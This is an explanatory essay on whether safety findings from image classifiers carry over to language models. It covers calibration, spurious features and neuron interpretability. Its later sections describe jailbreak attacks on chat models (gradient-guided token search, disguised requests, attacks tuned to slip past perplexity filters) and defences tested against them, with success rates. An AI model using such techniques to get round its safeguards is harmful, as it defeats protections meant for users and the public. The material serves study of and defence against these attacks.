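# When safety findings from vision models carry over to language models

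## The vision findings and what a fair retest requires

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture's pixels and gives a probability to each label in a fixed list, such as "cat" or "bicycle". A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Between 2013 and about 2021, researchers learned much of what they knew about how neural networks fail from image classifiers. They found that tiny changes to a picture can make a network mislabel it, and that training against such changes reduces accuracy. They also found that large networks are overconfident, that networks rely on accidental cues such as the background of a photograph, and that some single neurons respond to things a person can name.

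Language models have since become the systems most people use, and researchers have rerun many of the old experiments on them. Some findings held up, some reversed, and for others it is hard to say what the equivalent experiment would be. This matters because anyone who borrows a defence or a test from the vision literature assumes that the finding it relies on still holds.

### How the two kinds of network work

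A colour photograph reaches an image classifier as a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel. The network does arithmetic on these numbers over many layers and ends with one score for each label. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. If label k has the score zₖ, its probability is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the labels. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "horse" give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

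Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for one picture is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. If the picture does show a cat, the loss here is about 0.41. Doubling all three scores, to 4, 2 and 0, leaves the ranking of the labels unchanged but raises the probability of "cat" to 87% and lowers the loss to 0.14. So a network that already gets its training pictures right can keep lowering its loss just by becoming more confident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used this effect to explain why large networks are overconfident.

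A language model's tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the network looks up an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that makes a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI released it together with its training data and intermediate versions. In the smaller Olmo 3 model, each embedding is 4,096 numbers long. The embeddings pass through 32 layers of a transformer, a design in which each position in the text can draw on earlier positions. The network then outputs one score for every token in the vocabulary, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is −log p of the token that actually came next. In that narrow sense a language model is a classifier too, with its vocabulary as the label list. To write a paragraph,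 it picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again.

Brightening a pixel by one unit out of 255 is imperceptible, but tokens are discrete, so "not" cannot be changed by a similarly small amount. The formulas don't show this difference. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021), a survey of research on text, lists it first among the reasons why ideas from vision do not always transfer directly.

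Vision and language models can both be trained in several stages. Pretraining comes first and uses a large general dataset, while fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for one task. Many image classifiers of the 2010s skipped pretraining and learned only from the labelled pictures for their task, but modern language models need it. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained the smaller Olmo 3 on 5.93 trillion tokens from sources including web pages, scientific papers and code, then continued training it on 100 billion tokens of selected material and 50 billion tokens weighted towards long documents. This produced a base model, which continues whatever text it receives.

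Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Olmo 3 was first fine-tuned on example responses, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the data for all of this at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining text. The 100-billion-token stage before post-training also deliberately included instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning, so a "base model" of 2025 has already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text.

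### Five findings from image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported that the alteration to a picture can be too small for a person to see. The weakness has not gone away, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still treats it as normal for convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters across a picture and were the standard image classifiers of the 2010s.

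The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which means training the model on inputs altered to make it fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it to lower the error on MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digits. But *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reported that it reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures by under 1% on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that robustness and accuracy can conflict in principle. They observed that adversarial training raises accuracy when data is scarce and lowers it when data is plentiful.

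In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the networks of that time were overconfident, meaning that their confidence in their answers was higher than their accuracy justified. The mismatch grew as networks became deeper and wider.

No single paper first identified the reliance on spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not in general. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, drew together older literatures that had called it "dataset bias" or the "Clever Hans effect". In the best-known example, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* that a commercial tagging service recognised cows in a pasture but missed them by the sea. They also found that a classifier of wild animals made about twice as many errors at camera locations that were not in its training data. Image models still rely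 on spurious features. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), ordinarily trained networks often attended to the background behind a bird instead of the bird.

The last finding is about what single units inside a network respond to. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared units with a large set of human-labelled visual concepts and found many that matched one, such as a lamp or a wheel. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied neurons one by one and described detectors for curves and for dog heads. The companion article *Curve Detectors* reports curve neurons in every vision model its authors had explored in detail. Olah and colleagues also found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, such as one that fired for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

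### What counts as carrying over

A finding carries over if the same comparison, repeated on language models, gives a result in the same direction. For example, "Large networks are overconfident" is a claim about how confidence changes as networks grow, so a retest has to compare smaller and larger language models. Comparing one language model's calibration (the agreement between its confidence and its accuracy) with one image classifier's does not test that claim.

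A retest can support the vision finding or contradict it. Guo and colleagues reported early, partial support in their 2017 calibration paper, where they also tested networks that classify documents and found that those networks' confidence was unreliable too. But they varied depth and width only in image networks, so the finding about size had still not been tested on text.

Sometimes no comparable test exists. Wang and colleagues point out that when answers come from a fixed list, robustness has a clear definition, which is whether the model still gives the right label after the input is altered. Open-ended answers have no such label, so testing them first requires a trustworthy way to judge whether two paragraphs give the same answer. Even with a fixed list, swapping a word can change the correct label, whereas a faint change to an image's pixels doesn't change what the image shows. Wang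 and colleagues cite a check of several text-altering methods in which a significant portion of the altered sentences no longer had the original label or left human raters in disagreement, so a model that changes its answer to such a sentence may well be right.

The remaining possibility is that later vision research overturned the finding, as happened with overconfidence. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured 180 image models and found that the newest were among the best calibrated, and that under distribution shift (test data unlike the training data) larger models did better, the reverse of the 2017 trend. A well-calibrated language model is therefore consistent with the 2021 vision results, and anyone who compares it only with the 2017 result may mistake a change over time for a difference between vision and language.

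The 2013 paper that introduced adversarial examples also claimed that individual neurons are no more meaningful than random mixtures of neurons. Bau and colleagues found evidence against this when they randomly mixed a layer's neurons while keeping all the layer's information, and 80% of the distinct concept detectors vanished. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) reported an exception to the finding that adversarial training lowers accuracy. Training on altered pictures alone did lower it, but combining them with clean ones could raise it.

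### What changes along with the input

Even when a finding clearly reverses between vision and language models, the cause remains uncertain, because a researcher who moves from images to text usually also changes the architecture, pretraining data, size, loss, stopping rule, label set and metric. The table compares the 110-layer classifier from the 2017 calibration study, trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-100 dataset, with the smaller of the Olmo 3 base models.

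| | Classifier of Guo and colleagues | Base model of Ettinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Convolutional network | Transformer |
| Pretraining data | None | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Size | 110 layers | 32 layers, 7 billion parameters |
| Loss | Cross-entropy on one label per picture | Cross-entropy on the next token at every position |
| Stopping rule | Hundreds of passes over the same pictures | About one pass over the pretraining text |
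| Label set | 100 categories | About 100,000 tokens |
| Metric | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Accuracy on benchmarks; probability given to reference answers |

Some rows can mislead. The loss has the same formula in both columns but is applied to different things. "Size" means depth and width in the vision literature and the number of parameters in the language literature, and the old classifier is the bigger network if size is measured in layers.

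If the base model turns out to be the better calibrated of the two, we could not tell from the comparison whether text or training was the reason, because either would be expected to produce that gap. The causes of poor calibration that Guo and colleagues proposed are not specific to images. They attributed overconfidence to networks continuing to train on examples they have already learned, when only more confidence can lower the loss. A model that reads its data about once has little opportunity to do this. Guo and colleagues also linked poor calibration to weak weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and to batch normalisation, a way of rescaling numbers between layers that Olmo 3 does not use.

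The spurious-feature finding has the same problem, as a toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows. They trained a network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared in one of two corners and moons in one of the other two. The network, in which every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, learned the corners and ignored the shapes. The researchers note that a convolutional network's design would have prevented this shortcut, so whether the failure appears with the same pictures and labels depends on the architecture.

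A fair retest changes one thing at a time, as Minderer and colleagues did. They pretrained one family of convolutional classifiers on datasets ranging from 1.3 million to 300 million pictures. Accuracy rose but calibration showed no consistent change, so the amount of pretraining could not explain why other families were better calibrated. Size could not explain it either, since resizing a model never gave it the mix of accuracy and calibration found in the best families. They therefore speculated that architecture was the main reason. One of their best-calibrated families was a transformer, a design that came from language research. Researchers can therefore test the language architecture on images, where any effect they find cannot be due to text.

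### Three generations of retest

Retests on text fall into three generations, and they differ in how many of the seven things they change.

Before about 2018, researchers mostly trained text classifiers from scratch on labelled documents, like the ones in the 2017 calibration study. These models keep the fixed label list, loss and metrics of an image classifier, so they best isolate the effect of changing the input from images to text, although hardly anyone would now build an assistant on one.

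Fine-tuned encoders such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, came next. They learn to fill in hidden words during pretraining, and fine-tuning then adapts them to a task with a fixed list of labels. They are scored the same way as the earlier models, but pretraining is now a factor in the comparison. Much of the robustness research that Wang and colleagues survey concerns these encoders and the generation before them.

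Generative assistants differ greatly from image classifiers. They answer in free text, post-training has reshaped their behaviour, and their attackers usually want a response that the makers meant to prevent, whereas attackers of image classifiers wanted a wrong label.

Comparing the generations in order is useful because they all work with text. If a finding holds for document classifiers but fails for assistants, text alone cannot explain the failure, and pretraining, size or post-training becomes a more likely cause. If it fails in every generation, text becomes a much more likely cause. Post-training is the easiest of these causes to isolate because Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3 as it stood after each stage of training. Anyone can run the same test on the base model and on the assistant made from it, which have the same architecture and size.

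## Four views on how far vision findings travel

Researchers who know both the vision and the language literature disagree about what to expect from the retests. Some think most vision findings will also hold for text. Others think text changes the problem too much for most findings to carry over. A third group, which includes people who have spent years breaking other researchers' defences, says the lessons about how to run a test are more useful than the results. Some research on calibration suggests a fourth view, that training matters more than whether a network processes images or text. These views overlap, so someone could reasonably hold two of them.

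### Findings travel far

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued for this view in 2022. He had earlier argued that neural networks gain new abilities too abruptly for anyone to forecast them by extending current trends. He now added that experimental findings often still hold after such jumps.

Adversarial examples were his clearest case. Researchers discovered them in 2013, and by 2022 neural networks had changed in kind at least twice: pretraining had become standard, and models had become able to pick up a task from a handful of examples (few-shot learning). Adversarial examples persisted through both changes. As far as Steinhardt knew, they affected every existing neural network, and the main partial remedy, adversarial training, was the same for every architecture and kind of data.

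Steinhardt made a similar argument about data efficiency. From about 2016, papers showed that a pretrained network needs fewer labelled examples than one that starts from random weights, and more and better pretraining data seemed to reduce the number further. Anyone who extrapolated that trend to its limit would have predicted few-shot learning. Steinhardt bet that the trend would hold in nearly every domain, until models needed about as few examples as information theory allows.

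His remaining example, which he admitted was fuzzier and more of a prediction, concerns what networks do with inputs that their training data doesn't settle. On a scale from 0 (random behaviour) to 10 (exactly the intended behaviour), he put networks at about 8, provided that the training data is reasonably diverse and the network is already accurate on familiar inputs (around 97% or better on a two-way choice). A model that has seen only American streets may still misread a French sign, but mostly by ignoring the words or by treating the sign as the American one it most resembles. If a network has only a few plausible ways to go wrong, a little extra evidence about what people want should be enough to select the right behaviour.

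Steinhardt turned to biology for a longer track record. The phage group, who helped found molecular biology, studied bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, because they were the simplest system available. The group went on to discover restriction enzymes, the basis of genetic engineering, though some biologists had doubted that anything so simple could teach them much. Jacques Monod later worked out how genes regulate one another by studying the bacterium *E. coli*. Steinhardt anticipated the objection that living things share ancestors and neural networks don't. He had some sympathy with it, but pointed out that it was far from obvious at the time that the phage group's approach would work, and that common ancestry alone doesn't guarantee that findings will carry over. Gene regulation works slightly differently in bacteria and in people, yet most of the essential findings hold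 for both. He thought findings carry over because of some mechanism, which people often recognise only in hindsight.

One reader objected that the phage researchers had an advantage because they already knew a great deal about humans and were looking in bacteria for mechanisms that humans share. A fairer comparison would be an alien biologist who has never met a human and has to work out what humans are like from *E. coli*. The alien might conclude that we reproduce by splitting in two and navigate by chemical gradients.

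This objection does more damage to Steinhardt's forecasts about future AI than to the comparison between vision and language models, because researchers already have both kinds of model and can check. A bigger problem is his own proviso that findings generalise if one thinks about which generalisation is the right one. A person can do that thinking after the results are in, and someone free to pick the looser wording will conclude that every finding carries over. For example, "Some inputs fool every network" has carried over to language models, but "Changes too small to see fool every network" has no clear meaning for text.

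Steinhardt's prediction about remedies is easier to disprove. He expected any eventual solution to adversarial examples to include adversarial training as a major component. That prediction would be wrong if someone made language models reliably robust by other means, such as filters around the model, and by 2023 a group based mainly at the University of Maryland had early evidence that this might be possible.

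### Language is a different domain

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tried standard vision defences on chat models. They were defending against jailbreaks found by automatic search. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its makers trained it to refuse.

Their argument starts with how much computation that search takes. An attacker can use an image classifier's gradient to find which way to nudge each pixel to make the network's answer worse, and computing the gradient once can be enough. With text, the gradient may point towards an embedding that belongs to no token, so the attacker has to test real tokens thousands of times. The attack that Jain and colleagues used as their benchmark allowed up to 513,000 model evaluations, and they estimate that existing attacks on text take five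 to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in vision.

Adversarial training needs a steady supply of new attacks, so it is much less attractive for defending language models, where crafting a single attack could take hours on several processors. In vision, even strong versions of adversarial training use fewer than ten gradient steps of attack for each step of training. The slowness of text attacks also makes simple defenses more useful. In vision, an attacker who must fool a classifier and evade a detector at the same time can usually do both, but the programs used to search for text attacks in 2023 often could not. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, simple filters and automatic rewording worked much better than results in vision had suggested.

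Jain and colleagues also wanted a different threat model, meaning the stated limits on what an attacker may change, what it may know and what resources it may use. Vision researchers usually limit the size of the change so that people won't notice it. Nobody proofreads what users type into a chatbot, so an attacker gains little by hiding changes, and the maximum input length is too high to matter. Jain and colleagues therefore proposed limiting the attacker's computation instead. Under a fixed limit, being allowed more tokens may leave the attacker worse off because there are more possible inputs to search, whereas being allowed larger changes to an image can only help.

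They also thought that the usual assumption in vision research of a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the model and its defences, suited language models poorly. Companies keep their chatbots' parameters secret, and anyone who has a model's parameters can simply retrain it to stop refusing.

Jain and colleagues acknowledged that much of this depends on how good the search programs are. If someone built much better ones, they wrote, the security of language models would return to a state more like that of vision. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) has since measured attacks by the computation they use, much as Jain and colleagues proposed. Against one model with 7 billion parameters, gradient-guided search used about 400 trillion arithmetic operations per request, on average, before half of the attacks succeeded. Disguising the request in ways people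 had already devised reached the same success rate with about 23 trillion. The argument therefore has a gap, because the difficulty of searching over text slows down an attacker who has to search but does much less against one who already has a trick that works.

### The lessons of method travel better than the results

In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini presented his own field as a cautionary tale for people working on AI alignment. He said researchers had written more than nine thousand papers in ten years about small changes to images and had made very limited progress.

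The record is discouraging because image defences are so easy to test. An attack uses the same gradient method as training but adjusts the input to raise the loss, so anyone who can train a network can attack it. Researchers still made mistakes when testing their defences. Carlini described a defence from a leading security conference whose developers had attacked their own classifier and found, strangely, that the attack made it more accurate. He changed one character in the code to reverse the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell to 5%, compared with 92% on unaltered pictures.

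To show that the paper he had picked was not unusually bad, he also presented the best results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten categories. In 2020 a standard attack gave researchers a common way of scoring defences, and progress up to then looked roughly linear. Extending that line by four years, he would have expected about 90% accuracy under attack, but the results plateaued.

Carlini expected language models to be harder to defend than image classifiers. Correctly classifying a picture is a goal that can be written as a formula, but nobody has a formula that equals 1 whenever a model gives dangerous instructions and 0 otherwise, let alone one that changes smoothly enough to guide a search. In reply to a question, he granted that text might be easier to defend, since an image classifier takes in about a million continuous numbers and a language model takes in perhaps a thousand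 words from a fixed vocabulary. But he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, and he didn't think anyone knew how to do that for a language model.

Carlini also co-wrote a position paper that develops the complaint, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025). Rando, Zhang and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to what counts as a failure. If an attacker turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, the answer "dog" is correct, so vision researchers had a reason to limit how far the picture could change. A chatbot should withhold instructions for a bomb whatever the input, so there is no obvious limit to set on the input. They also report that people were still finding stronger attacks than automated methods could, which leaves defenders with no automatic way to look for the worst case. Scoring is unreliable too, because researchers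 commonly use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and a defence that used the same judge as its filter would be guaranteed a perfect score.

Some researchers think the task of defending models has become simpler, because a classifier must still output "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole, while a chatbot should never give out certain information. Rando and colleagues answer that a user can break a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Others point out that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be generally true, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case. They recommend working on narrow, exactly defined problems until somebody can solve one.

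Two papers led by Leo Schwinn warn that language-model research could repeat the mistakes of vision research. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, blamed much of the slow progress in vision on faulty tests that made new defences look stronger than they were, and used a recent language-model defence to show how easily this could happen again. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, counted more than 50 published defences that failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

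The 2025 paper also describes a vision method that did not carry over to language models. Researchers used to check a test by giving the attacker unlimited freedom to change the image. Since the attacker could replace the whole picture, the attack had to succeed, and a failure meant the test was faulty. Automated attacks on language models often failed even with unlimited freedom, so a failure no longer shows that the test is faulty. The principle of testing a defence against an attacker who knows about it has carried over better than the procedures for doing so.

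Schwinn and colleagues were right to warn about repeating vision's mistakes, but they were too pessimistic about outside scrutiny. They thought a long series of broken defences was unlikely for language models because few outsiders would have the money or incentive to re-examine the defences. That same year, as Ehghaghi and colleagues recount, Nasr and colleagues got past 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had reported almost no successful attacks.

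### Training explains the differences

Calibration research suggests another way to divide the findings, by the size of the training dataset. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) note that the small networks of the early 2000s were well calibrated, the image classifiers of 2017 were overconfident, and the newest image classifiers and language models are well calibrated again. The difference between images and text cannot explain this history. Błasiok and colleagues trace the 2017 problem to small datasets, which the classifiers fitted completely. On a massive dataset, lowering the training loss also lowers the loss on new data.

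Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, had already tested the idea using only images. They trained networks to tell cars from trucks using a synthetic dataset of five million small pictures. Some networks saw the same 10,000 pictures 100 times, while others received fresh pictures on every pass. The networks given fresh pictures stayed well calibrated, even while they still made many mistakes, but those given repeated pictures became overconfident.

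One network went through both conditions in a single training run. For roughly the first thousand steps, its average calibration error stayed below 5 percentage points, although it got more than 20% of new pictures wrong. By the end, it was nearly certain of almost every answer, so its confidence exceeded its accuracy by almost its entire error rate. Only the length of training had changed, since the architecture and the pictures were the same throughout.

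This makes the stopping rule important too. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) found that calibration and the ability to tell classes apart reach their best at different points in training, so stopping at the lowest loss on held-out data gives a compromise that is best for neither.

The general claim is that networks with the same training and the same stopping point should behave alike, whatever their input. Language models offer a way to test this, because one can hold the input fixed and vary the training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports that base models are well calibrated when they answer questions, as a by-product of their training loss, and that reinforcement learning to follow instructions systematically breaks this calibration. But it also reports that base models lose their calibration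 when they reason step by step before answering, without any further training. So training cannot fully explain even calibration.

Outside calibration, some of the best support for this view comes from CLIP, a model that learns from captioned images and handles unfamiliar kinds of images unusually well. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) concluded that the main cause of this robustness was the choice of training data, rather than the captions, the size of the training set or the form of the loss. Adversarial examples are a harder case for this view because text tokens are discrete, and changing the training schedule can't make them continuous. Extending the view to adversarial examples is therefore an extrapolation.

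### Common ground

The people who study attacks disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Steinhardt, Jain and Carlini all accept that language models have adversarial examples and that nobody has a complete defence. Jain and Carlini also agree that searching over text is hard, but they draw opposite conclusions when a search fails. Jain and colleagues see some evidence that the defence is worth having, while Carlini suspects that the tester has missed a vulnerability.

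Jain and colleagues do disagree with Schwinn and colleagues about secrecy. Jain's group notes that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID owe much of their security to hidden parameters, and thinks defences that rely on this deserve study. Schwinn's group answers that such defences have failed repeatedly in machine learning, and that a white-box test is the best way to tell whether a defence is sound. Both can be right, since a company wants to know whether its product will resist attacks this year and a scientist wants to know why networks fail.

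Steinhardt holds that a finding carries over when its mechanism does, and the calibration researchers propose a mechanism for overconfidence, which is repeated passes over a small dataset. If they are right, overconfidence should appear in a language model trained that way and be absent from one that wasn't. Either result would support the mechanism, even if the main 2017 finding about large networks does not hold for language models.

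### Six disputed questions

The remaining disagreements come down to six questions, and for each one it is possible to say in advance which results would favour whom.

If Jain and colleagues are right that the discreteness of text protects language models, a model should be fragile when an attacker can adjust its embeddings, which are continuous, and much sturdier when the attacker has to supply real tokens. Steinhardt's view would gain support if search programs made text as easy to attack as images. The training explanation would gain support if post-training changed how hard a model was to attack while its size and vocabulary stayed the same. Ehghaghi and colleagues found some sign of this when they attacked one model after each stage of its post-training. The model was most robust after fine-tuning on example answers, then became easier to attack again after the later stages. Carlini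 would first want to know whether the attacks were strong enough to test the model's robustness.

The argument over whether robustness must reduce accuracy began within vision. Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, argued that standard adversarial changes work by flipping features that help to classify pictures. As evidence, they showed that a model can learn from those changes alone and still do well on ordinary test pictures. If they are right, a network that ignores such features loses some accuracy. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied by constructing adversarial examples that are errors of the classifier and reflect nothing in the data. Removing errors of that kind might not reduce accuracy. If adversarial training keeps reducing language models' ordinary ability, at every model size and with every amount of data, the vision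 finding carries over, which supports Steinhardt's view. If the loss disappears for text but not for images under matching conditions, language differs from vision in this respect. If the loss rises and falls with the training data in both, that would suggest it comes from training.

The training explanation could most easily fail on overconfidence. It implies that a base model trained on its data for about one pass should be well calibrated at any size, and that many passes over a small fine-tuning dataset should make the same model overconfident. If larger base models turned out to be more overconfident than smaller ones with the same training, the 2017 finding would have carried over. If one pass over fresh data gave good calibration for images but bad calibration for text, the input would be the more likely cause. Researchers also have to decide what to measure, because a free-text answer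 has no single confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues sample many answers to a question, group those that mean the same, and treat the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Prompting the model for a percentage may give a different result, which is the kind of problem Rando and Schwinn warn about.

Pretraining may make a network rely less on spurious features by giving it better ones, or it may make no difference because the shortcut still predicts the fine-tuning labels. The cleanest test would take an image model and a text model, train a pretrained and an untrained copy of each on the same biased dataset, and compare the copies' worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the subgroup of test examples where a model does worst. If pretraining helped both models equally, that would support the training explanation. If it helped only the text model, that would support the view that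 language is different. If it helped neither, the old finding would have carried over.

It is also unclear how much the training data determines the way a model generalises. Steinhardt's 8 out of 10 implies that networks trained on the same data should mostly generalise from it in the same few ways, and the CLIP result is consistent with this. Researchers can test this by training several networks on identical data, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the examples, and checking whether the networks agree on unfamiliar inputs. Agreement in both image and text models would support Steinhardt's view and would also fit the view that the differences come from training. If the networks agreed on familiar inputs but disagreed on unfamiliar ones, the data would determine less than either side supposes, and a single test score would be weak evidence about any one model. If only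 the text models disagreed, that would be a reason to treat language separately.

The last dispute is about the unit of meaning inside a network. Image networks contain both readable neurons and polysemantic ones, which respond to several unrelated features. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, so the natural unit is a combination of neurons. Finding the same mixture of readable and unreadable neurons in language models would support Steinhardt's side. If neurons in language models were far less readable than those in an image network of similar size and training, the more likely reason would be text. If readability changed with training in both kinds of network, the more likely reason would be training. Someone who names a neuron based on the inputs that activate it most can easily be wrong,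 so by Carlini's standard the name is weak evidence until someone correctly predicts what errors the model will make when that neuron is switched off.

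## Does discrete text protect language models from adversarial examples?

Vision researchers work with an exact definition of an adversarial example. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, start from a picture x and count an altered picture x′ as an adversarial example if it is close to x and the classifier gets it wrong:

D(x, x′) ≤ ε and c(x′) ≠ c*(x)

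Here c(x′) is the classifier's answer, c*(x) is the correct label, D is a distance measure and ε is the attacker's limit. D is often the largest change to any single value in the picture, and a common limit is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The other usual choice is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attacker looks for the change within the limit that raises the loss the most.

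Because text is discrete, attackers can't change it in small steps along a gradient, which is their best method for finding adversarial examples. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether this makes language models harder to fool or only harder to test.

### Why one step can be enough for a picture

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values that an attacker can adjust, and the network's gradient shows which way to move each one to raise the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed moving all of them at once, each by the full limit:

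x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

If the loss rises linearly over so short a distance, the total rise is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the 150,528 slopes. Even tiny slopes can therefore add up to a rise large enough to cause a wrong answer. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet after this single step, for limits from 2 to 32.

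Goodfellow and colleagues took the method's success as evidence that networks behave too much like straight lines. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found more bends in the direction of the attack than in random directions. This makes the explanation doubtful, but the attack still works. Attackers who want better results take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

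An attacker who can add 20 tokens to a request, from a vocabulary of 32,000, has about 10⁹⁰ combinations to choose from. A picture whose values can each move by up to 8 steps in either direction has far more possible versions, about 10¹⁸⁵⁰⁰⁰, but the attacker doesn't have to search through them, because they can follow the gradient from one valid picture to another. Text is harder because there are no valid inputs between combinations of tokens.

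A language model's gradient applies to embeddings, and the nearest real token may be so far away that the gradient no longer predicts how the loss will change. Search programs therefore use the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then run the model on many candidates to see which ones help the attack. Rando and colleagues describe this as extremely inefficient and close to random search.

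The previous section's test of whether discreteness protects a model compares attacks on tokens with attacks on the continuous numbers behind them. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) reports that an attacker who could change the internal activations of a single token could dictate up to about 100 tokens of the model's output, while attacks through real tokens were much weaker. This result favours the view that text differs from images in its vulnerability to attack.

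But most of the difference came from how many bits of input the attacker controlled. Each bit steered a similar amount of output whether the attacker changed tokens or embeddings. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 15 bits, while an embedding of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each carries more than 65,000. If the result holds generally, discrete text limits how much input an attacker can control but doesn't make the network itself less fragile.

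### What to limit when the input is text

Since a limit on the size of a change makes little sense for text, Jain and colleagues limited the attacker's computation instead. This choice affects which defences look successful. For example, a defence might leave every harmful input in place but make finding one a thousand times slower. It would fail by the standard used in vision, because the inputs still exist within the limit, but succeed by a standard based on computation, at least until someone writes a faster search program. Much of the later argument over Jain and colleagues' results is about which standard to use.

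### Three vision defences on chat models

Jain and colleagues tested their defences on two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Vicuna and Guanaco, against an attack that optimised 20 added tokens over 500 steps. They tried a detector, two kinds of preprocessing, and a version of adversarial training, which the next section covers.

The detector was a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how much a text surprises a language model, and its logarithm is the average next-token loss:

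log perplexity = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

Text produced by a search program tends to be gibberish, so its perplexity is high. Jain and colleagues set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in a standard collection of harmful requests, so the filter reacted to strange wording and not to harmful content. One version scored the whole prompt, and another scored it ten tokens at a time. The filters caught every optimised prompt on four of the five chat models tested and 99% on the fifth.

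They also flagged harmless prompts. On average, the whole-prompt version flagged 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed version 9%. Jain and colleagues thought that refusing about one in ten legitimate requests would be untenable, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

They then tried an attacker who knew about the filter, so the search program had to lower the perplexity of its text as well as get the model to comply. With a small weight on perplexity, nearly all the attacks got past the whole-prompt filter, but only about a fifth got past the windowed one. The best variant tested passed the windowed filter 32% of the time. When they raised the weight further, the attack did worse than asking the harmful question directly.

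For paraphrasing, ChatGPT reworded each prompt before the target model saw it, which was meant to keep the meaning but remove the optimised tokens. Retokenization is milder because it keeps the wording and changes only how the text is split into tokens. A tokenizer builds tokens by merging smaller pieces, and if it skips some merges at random, "studying" may reach the model as "study" and "ing". This breaks up the exact combination of tokens that the attacker found. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, with 40% of merges skipped in the retokenization tests.

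| Defence | Model | Plain request | With attack | With attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Paraphrasing | Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Paraphrasing | Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |
| Retokenization | Vicuna-7B | 6% | 79% | 52% |
| Retokenization | Guanaco-7B | 31% | 95% | 52% |
| Retokenization | Falcon-7B | 78% | 70% | 78% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, where the attack worked, paraphrasing removed nearly all of its effect and retokenization removed only part. Paraphrasing helped little on Alpaca because that model answered 95% of harmful requests with no attack at all, and rewording a prompt can't add refusals that training never produced. The small improvement came from ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing and sometimes refused to reword a harmful request. Falcon's results are also little evidence about retokenization, because the attack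 hadn't worked on that model in the first place.

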